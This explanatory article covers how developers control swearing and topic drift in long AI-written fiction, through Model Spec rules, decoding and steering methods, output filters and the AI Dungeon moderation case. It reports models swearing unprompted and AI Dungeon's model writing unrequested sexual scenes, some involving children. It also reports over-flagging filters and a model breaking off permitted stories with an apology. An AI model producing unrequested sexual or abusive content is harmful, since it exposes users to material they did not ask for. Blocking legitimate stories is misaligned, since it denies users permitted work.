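Fine-tuning makes an assistant follow its developer's idea of a good answer, which may include some swearing. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and trains them to follow it. The February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) makes avoiding swearing a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction, which context can override without an explicit request. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask for swearing.

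The October 2025 version kept the pirate example. It also gives the assistant's own earlier messages no authority over how it interprets higher-level principles (OpenAI, 2025), so a swear word in one answer doesn't permit another later in the conversation. Self-conditioning makes further swearing more likely, and training has to overcome that. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

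In August 2026, users began to report that ChatGPT was swearing in ordinary conversations. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Graham Barlow describes ChatGPT using the f-word to condemn a character's behavior during a chat about an animated series. Barlow had typed "God damn" earlier but nothing stronger. His colleagues had noticed similar language, and he found two Reddit threads about it.

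Users disagreed about the cause. Вильтовский reports in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* that one Reddit user thought ChatGPT was copying the user's style, while another, who had never sworn at it, suspected an attempt to sound more human. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) notes that the reports coincided with a new model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna, but that OpenAI had not confirmed a connection.

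According to Вильтовский, Barlow's explanation was that OpenAI had updated the Model Spec that week and that the document let context override the guideline against swearing. The timing fits, but the pirate example had been in the document for a year and a half. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention swearing, and the main changes they list for August 18 concerned teenagers, false premises and statements about the model's abilities. A change in the model or its fine-tuning is at least as likely to be the cause.

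All these reports are anecdotal and come only from people who noticed an unexpected swear word. Nobody counted how many conversations contained swearing before and after the change, or checked how many of the users had saved preferences that invited an informal tone.

OpenAI rewrote the document again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure built on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the rules on style. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override. A researcher who counts every swear word in ChatGPT's answers as a training failure will therefore include some that OpenAI's rules allow.

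## Outlines, steering and filters while the text is being written

Developers can also control a text as the model writes it, without changing the weights. A program around the model can specify what the next scene should contain, change the probabilities of individual tokens, or check each passage before the reader sees it.

### From a plan to a finished scene

Repeating an outline in the prompt at regular intervals can help a model stay on its subject. In 2022, Kevin Yang and colleagues built Re3, which used GPT-3 to turn a short premise into a setting, a cast of characters and an outline. GPT-3 then wrote the story in passages, with the plan in the prompt each time, and the program picked the continuations that best fitted the premise and the story so far. The researchers' next system, DOC (2023), used a much more detailed outline. Shi, Huang and Feng (2025), in *Long Story Generation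 via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory*, describe this as moving creative work from drafting to planning.

ConWriter, by Li and colleagues, is a recent descendant that checks each scene before starting the next. It turns the request into a list of scene descriptions and sets up two memories. The static memory holds what must not change, such as the premise, the story world's rules, the characters' attributes and the style. The dynamic memory holds the events so far, the state of each person and object, and any unresolved plot points.

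Suppose Marta's oar broke in the second scene, and the third should show her relighting the lamp. The program looks up the relevant entries in both memories and derives conditions for the scene. The lamp must be dark at the start and burning at the end, and Marta must not have two good oars. The program adds these conditions to the prompt, along with hints about mistakes this model tends to make, and the model drafts the scene.

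The program then checks the draft for broken conditions and for other errors of time, character, fact, common sense and style. It checks more closely where the model was unusually uncertain, but uncertainty alone can't fail a scene. If the draft ends with "She rowed home, pulling hard on both oars", the model rewrites only that sentence. Once the scene passes, the program adds it to the story and records in the dynamic memory that the lamp is lit. If a scene still fails after a set number of repairs, the program leaves it out. A finished chapter is a series of accepted scenes.

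### Consistency and theme

ConWriter's most convincing result came with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a minimum length of 3,000 words, where consistency errors fell from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words. These averages imply about ten detected errors in 20 stories without the method and one with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When Li and colleagues removed the dynamic memory, the checks on conditions or the uncertainty monitor, the count rose to about nine or ten, although those stories were also about twice as long.

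On five story-continuation tasks, ConWriter's checking raised token use to three times that of direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, eight times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times with GPT-5.4-nano. ConWriter was also unreliable with GPT-5 at 6,000 words or more. After many corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place, or fixed them but missed the required length.

These results are about contradictions. Keeping the premise in memory ought to reduce topic drift too, but Li and colleagues did not measure drift.

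Shi and colleagues asked readers about theme. Their system, Story Generator, writes its outline one piece at a time, so the outline could drift. A long-term memory keeps the topic, the characters and the main goal, and a short-term memory keeps the two latest pieces of the outline. If those two pieces are too similar, the program adds a new obstacle to the main character's goal. This should prevent repetition while keeping the story on topic, because the new material has to connect to the goal.

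Readers compared pairs of stories of at least 10,000 words and judged, among other things, whether the beginning, middle and end shared a theme. The table gives the percentage of readers who found no theme drift.

| Rival system | Rival's stories | Story Generator's stories |
|---|---|---|
| DOC | 61.7% | 89.1% |
| EX3 | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| RecurrentGPT | 0% | 92.5% |

Story Generator's score varied from 73.3% to 92.5% depending on which system it was compared with, so readers probably judged each story partly against the other. The comparison with DOC was uneven. DOC ran on GPT-3.5-turbo without its controller, the part that keeps passages close to the outline, because the controller needs access to the model's weights. Story Generator used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well as GPT-3.5-turbo, which may account for some of its advantage. The researchers didn't test a version without the memories,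 so the study is modest evidence that the whole system reduces topic drift and weaker evidence that the memories are the reason.

### Length and section titles

A plan is of little use if the model stops partway through it. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOLTBench, a benchmark in which models must write documents of 5 to 500 sections, with each request repeated five times. It measures volatility as the standard deviation of the five lengths divided by their average. Every model tested failed to complete the task when asked for more than 50 sections. Some stopped early with a remark like "I hope these sections are helpful", and others jumped from an early section to the last one.

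The researchers also measured models' attention to the instructions as the models wrote a 40-section diary. Attention normally peaked at the start of each section. In one small Qwen2.5 model, it fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. This fits the idea that an opening can lose its influence while it is still in the context window, though He and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

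GLoBo counts the words in each section as the model writes. Once the section reaches its target length and the model ends a sentence or paragraph, GLoBo strongly raises the probability of the next section's title. If the model runs about 100 tokens over without such a break, GLoBo raises it anyway. It also blocks the end token until the last section, along with stock closing remarks. The method slowed one model only slightly, from 20.4 to 18.2 tokens per second.

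GLoBo's average output was 148% longer than that of LongWriter-8B, a separate model fine-tuned for long output, and its volatility was 69% lower. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes both figures as improvements over the base model. The table shows the results for a story of 100 sections with a target of 20,000 words.

| Model | Average length | Volatility | Quality score from a judge model |
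|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 words | 45.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 words | 17.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo | 15,651 words | 14.0% | 86.7% |

Compared with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it ran on, GLoBo increased the length about 35 times and reduced volatility only slightly.

None of these figures measures whether the text stays on topic. A separate VOLTBench test comes closer by requiring some sections to follow a given theme, contain a keyword or begin with a certain letter. When 100 of the 500 sections had such requirements, no model met them in more than 40. GLoBo's titles might help, since a heading like "The lamp goes out" is a fresh reminder of the subject, but only if someone has planned them in advance.

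### Matching the entropy of human text

Entropy-aligned decoding addresses the gap that Braverman and colleagues measured between human text and a model's own long output. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, adjust the probability of each token according to how uncertain the model is likely to be after it. If q(y) is the ordinary probability of token y, and H(y) is the expected entropy of the next few tokens after y, the new probability is

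$$q_\alpha(y)\;\propto\;q(y)\,e^{-\alpha H(y)}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two words are equally likely, but the expected entropy is 6 nats after one and 11 after the other. An α of 0.2 raises the chance of the word that leads to more predictable text from 50% to 73%. A negative α would favor the other word. The researchers set α by comparing the model with human text, so that the model's choices lead to about as much uncertainty as people's do.

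The program, called EPIC, calculates which tokens the random draw could still select. It looks ahead only from those, usually a handful, because looking ahead from every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow.

On prompts from the WritingPrompts forum, a judge model preferred EPIC's stories 58% of the time over those from min-p, another rule that drops unlikely tokens. The figure for top-p sampling was 51%. EPIC's stories were also less similar to one another. EPIC solved 85.4% of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.3% for greedy decoding. All the percentages reported for that test fit a sample of 82 problems, which would make the difference five problems.

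Ahmed and Singh did not measure topic drift. Their calibration test covered only the next four tokens, too few to show that Marta's story will be about fishing permits two pages later. A fixed α also pushes in only one direction, so it can't correct both gibberish and repetition in the same text.

### Steering the choice of words

Filtering the corpus can make a model less likely to swear at all, but a developer may want to control swearing scene by scene. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, do this with two helper models, one fine-tuned on clean text and the other on coarse text. At each step, all three models read the story so far and give every token a score. If z is the base model's list of scores, z⁺ the clean model's and z⁻ the coarse model's, the new probabilities are

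$$\tilde P=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z+\alpha\,(z^+-z^-)\big)$$

Softmax is the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, and α sets the strength of the steering. In terms of the three models' probabilities, this is the same as

$$\tilde P(x)\;\propto\;P(x)\left(\frac{P^+(x)}{P^-(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A word becomes more likely if the clean model gives it a higher probability than the coarse model does. Suppose Marta's oar breaks and the base model is choosing among three words for her to say. The probabilities are invented.

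| Word | Base | Clean | Coarse | Result with α = 1 | Result with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 50% | 50% | 40% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| "Shit" | 30% | 10% | 40% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| "Well" | 20% | 40% | 20% | 36.4% | 50.0% |

For "Shit" with α = 2, the result is 0.30 × (0.10/0.40)², or 0.019. Dividing by the sum of the three results, 1.6, gives a probability of 1.2%. The steering nearly removes the swear word, but it also makes "Well" the most likely word, only because polite commenters use it more than rude ones. Strong steering can therefore change a character's voice as well as reduce the swearing.

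Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the helpers on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic public comments, all labelled by people. They steered GPT-2 Large with α set to 2 and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic openings, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening.

| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Continued training on clean documents | 36.0% | 31.2 |
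| Clean helper writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Steering with the coarse helper only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Steering with both helpers | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The clean helper did little by itself. Most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two helpers, which share the style of online comments and differ mainly in toxicity. In a human comparison, readers judged the steered text less toxic than ordinary GPT-2's 10 percentage points more often than the reverse, and found it equally fluent. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train a useful coarse helper, so someone could build one for swearing with little data.

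Running three models of equal size takes up to about three times the computation of running one, though small helpers worked about as well as large ones. The steering acts at every token, so it doesn't grow more distant as the text gets longer, as a label at the start does. But the helpers also condition on the preceding text. If several pages are already full of swearing, even the clean helper may assign a higher probability to more of it, which would weaken the contrast between the helpers. Samples of 20 tokens are too short to show whether that happens.

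### Changing the prompt's embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave the token probabilities alone and change the prompt. Their method, TIDE, works on the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. Let X be these numbers and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation they lead to. The program makes N slightly altered copies by adding random noise $U_i$, scaled by a small number μ, and has the model write a continuation from each. It then estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

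$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

The program estimates the direction that raises the score by adding the noise that raised it and subtracting the noise that lowered it. It then moves X a step the opposite way and repeats the process until the score drops below 0.5. The changes are so small that the numbers still decode to the same words.

The table gives results for GPT-2 Large on 1,199 openings chosen to provoke toxic text. RAD is a comparison method that uses a separately trained model to adjust the token probabilities.

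| Method | At least one toxic continuation in three | Average highest score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.59 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| RAD, medium strength | 6.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.16 | 5.5 |

The 0.3% figure is less impressive than it looks because TIDE keeps working until Perspective's score falls below 0.5, and the researchers then used the same score and threshold to evaluate it. When they rescored the continuations with Detoxify, TIDE's average highest score was 0.114, compared with 0.121 for RAD at similar perplexity. The two were also nearly equal on Llama 3.1 8B, but TIDE kept a clear lead on Qwen3-4B.

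DExperts did much worse here than in the paper that introduced it. The prompts were harder, and the temperature was 0.1 instead of 1. A temperature that low makes one token so much more likely than the rest that moderate steering rarely changes which token is chosen. Saglam and Kalogerias explain the weak results of another steering method the same way.

To produce a 20-token continuation, TIDE took an average of 4.4 seconds per opening with GPT-2 Large and 9.0 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.6 and 1.0 seconds for RAD. A 5,000-word story contains about 335 pieces of that size, so processing them all at TIDE's average speed with GPT-2 Large would take about 25 minutes. Ordinary passages would need fewer steps, but at higher temperatures the researchers had to average eight continuations for every score, which adds computation. TIDE needs no training, but steering the token probabilities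 seems more practical for long fiction.

### Checking passages after the model writes them

An output filter lets the model write freely, then checks the result. If a passage fails, the program can block it, have a model rewrite it, or discard it and sample another. Blocking is simple but leaves a gap in the story. Rewriting keeps the plot, as in ConWriter's sentence repairs, but may flatten the tone. Resampling keeps the model's own style and works well when acceptable continuations are reasonably likely.

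Checking only the finished text becomes very wasteful as length grows. Suppose a story has n passages of 100 words, and the filter flags each with probability p, independently of the others. If one flagged passage means starting the whole story again, the average number of passages written per accepted story is

$$\frac{n}{(1-p)^n}$$

If the program checks each passage right after writing it and replaces only the flagged ones, it writes n/(1 − p) passages on average, where n is the number of passages in the finished text and p is the chance that a passage is flagged. The table uses a p of 1%.

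| Story | Words written, checking at the end | Words written, checking each passage |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words | About 8,300 | About 5,050 |
| 50,000 words | About 7.6 million | About 50,500 |

In practice, flags tend to cluster in a few stories, so checking at the end wouldn't be quite this bad. A developer could also repair the finished text instead of starting again, but later scenes may depend on the flagged one.

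A checker that sees only a short fragment may lack the context to judge it. "You filthy old thing" looks like an insult until the sentence before it shows that a character is talking to a lamp she is cleaning. The checker also can't tell whether the fragment comes from a crime novel or a bedtime story. It could reread everything written so far after each new passage, but in a story of 50 passages it would then read 1,275 passages in total instead of 50. A reasonable compromise is to give it the original request, a short summary of the story so far and the previous page.

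Even with context, resampling lets some coarse text through. Suppose half the model's drafts of a quarrel are coarse, and the filter misses 10% of the coarse drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. About 9.5% of the drafts that pass are still coarse. A filter that rarely lets coarse text through on ordinary pages can therefore do so quite often in the scenes that most need filtering.

### AI Dungeon

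The Utah company Latitude added filters to AI Dungeon, a popular storytelling game in which a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton, a co-founder of Latitude, built the 2019 version by fine-tuning the largest GPT-2. According to *Here Be Dragons*, the training text was 30 megabytes from an online choose-your-own-adventure forum. A Hacker News comment, apparently by the developer, names the site as chooseyourstory.com and says the stories were chosen for their second-person format ("You enter the cave"). The comment doesn't mention choosing them for clean content, and some were sexually explicit.

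The game attracted 100,000 players in its first month. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some of them sought out sexual stories, while others complained that the game introduced sexual themes they hadn't asked for. One trigger was trying to mount a dragon to travel. "Mount" also has a sexual meaning, and the model sometimes continued with that one. Ambiguous words can cause topic drift in the same way, as when a model moves from a cave bat to Batman. Players also reported early on that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Walton acknowledged the problem of unwanted sexual content within days of the launch.

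Latitude first added an optional safe mode that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that this mode improved the game's erotic writing because the model used more euphemisms. For a time, the company also tried automatically replacing the word "rape" with "respect", regardless of the sentence's meaning.

In July 2020 the game began using GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as a service. OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but made an exception for Latitude. In April 2021, a new OpenAI monitoring system showed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude began testing a new filter late that month. According to Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, Latitude admitted that it had not told players about the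 test in advance.

The filter flagged harmless text, including a reference to an "8-year-old laptop", presumably because it reacted to the age without using the noun that followed. Players were even angrier that employees would read flagged private stories, many of which involved only adults and broke no rule. Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content* quotes a player who accepted a ban on underage content but feared that the restrictions would keep expanding. Around the same time, another player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, and downloaded several hundred thousand of them.

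That player analyzed 188,000 of the stories and found words suggesting sexual content in 31%. The figure doesn't show how often the model introduced such content, because many players wanted it and Latitude allowed it between adults. The word search could also match innocent text. A fair estimate would count how many of the model's replies turned sexual in stories where the player had typed nothing sexual. No such count has appeared, so the evidence for unrequested material consists of complaints, though Latitude's co-founder accepted that they were real.

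Filtering what players type can stop prohibited requests, but it does nothing about a model that misreads "mount". Filtering the model's replies catches both problems, but shouldn't lead to punishing the player. An anonymous reader commenting on Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) complained that the game banned people for submitting text the model had written. This is a single unconfirmed account, but the error is easy to make when player and model write one text together.

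In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would pass the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player, as before. Techdirt notes that these models were slower. Latitude's own content rules still applied. In its later *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it encrypts stories and that no human moderates unpublished ones.

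Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes three settings that players can now choose from. Safe prevents sexual, hateful and violent content, Moderate limits some of it, and Mature removes these limits for players who confirm that they are adults. The setting applies to the player's account, so someone who has chosen Safe gets clean text even in a scenario written for adults. AI Dungeon's guidebook explains that players usually don't notice when a reply fails the filter, because the game generates several at once and can deliver another. With the error rates in the quarrel example, four drafts would all fail only about 5% of the time.

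A filter for sexual content involving minors stays on even at the Mature setting. If it blocks a story by mistake, the player can press a button to continue, and Latitude receives an anonymous copy of the story for review. Sometimes the story breaks off with an apology that the model can't continue. Latitude attributes this to the model's training, not its filter, and recommends trying again or adding an instruction such as "You are a writing assistant".
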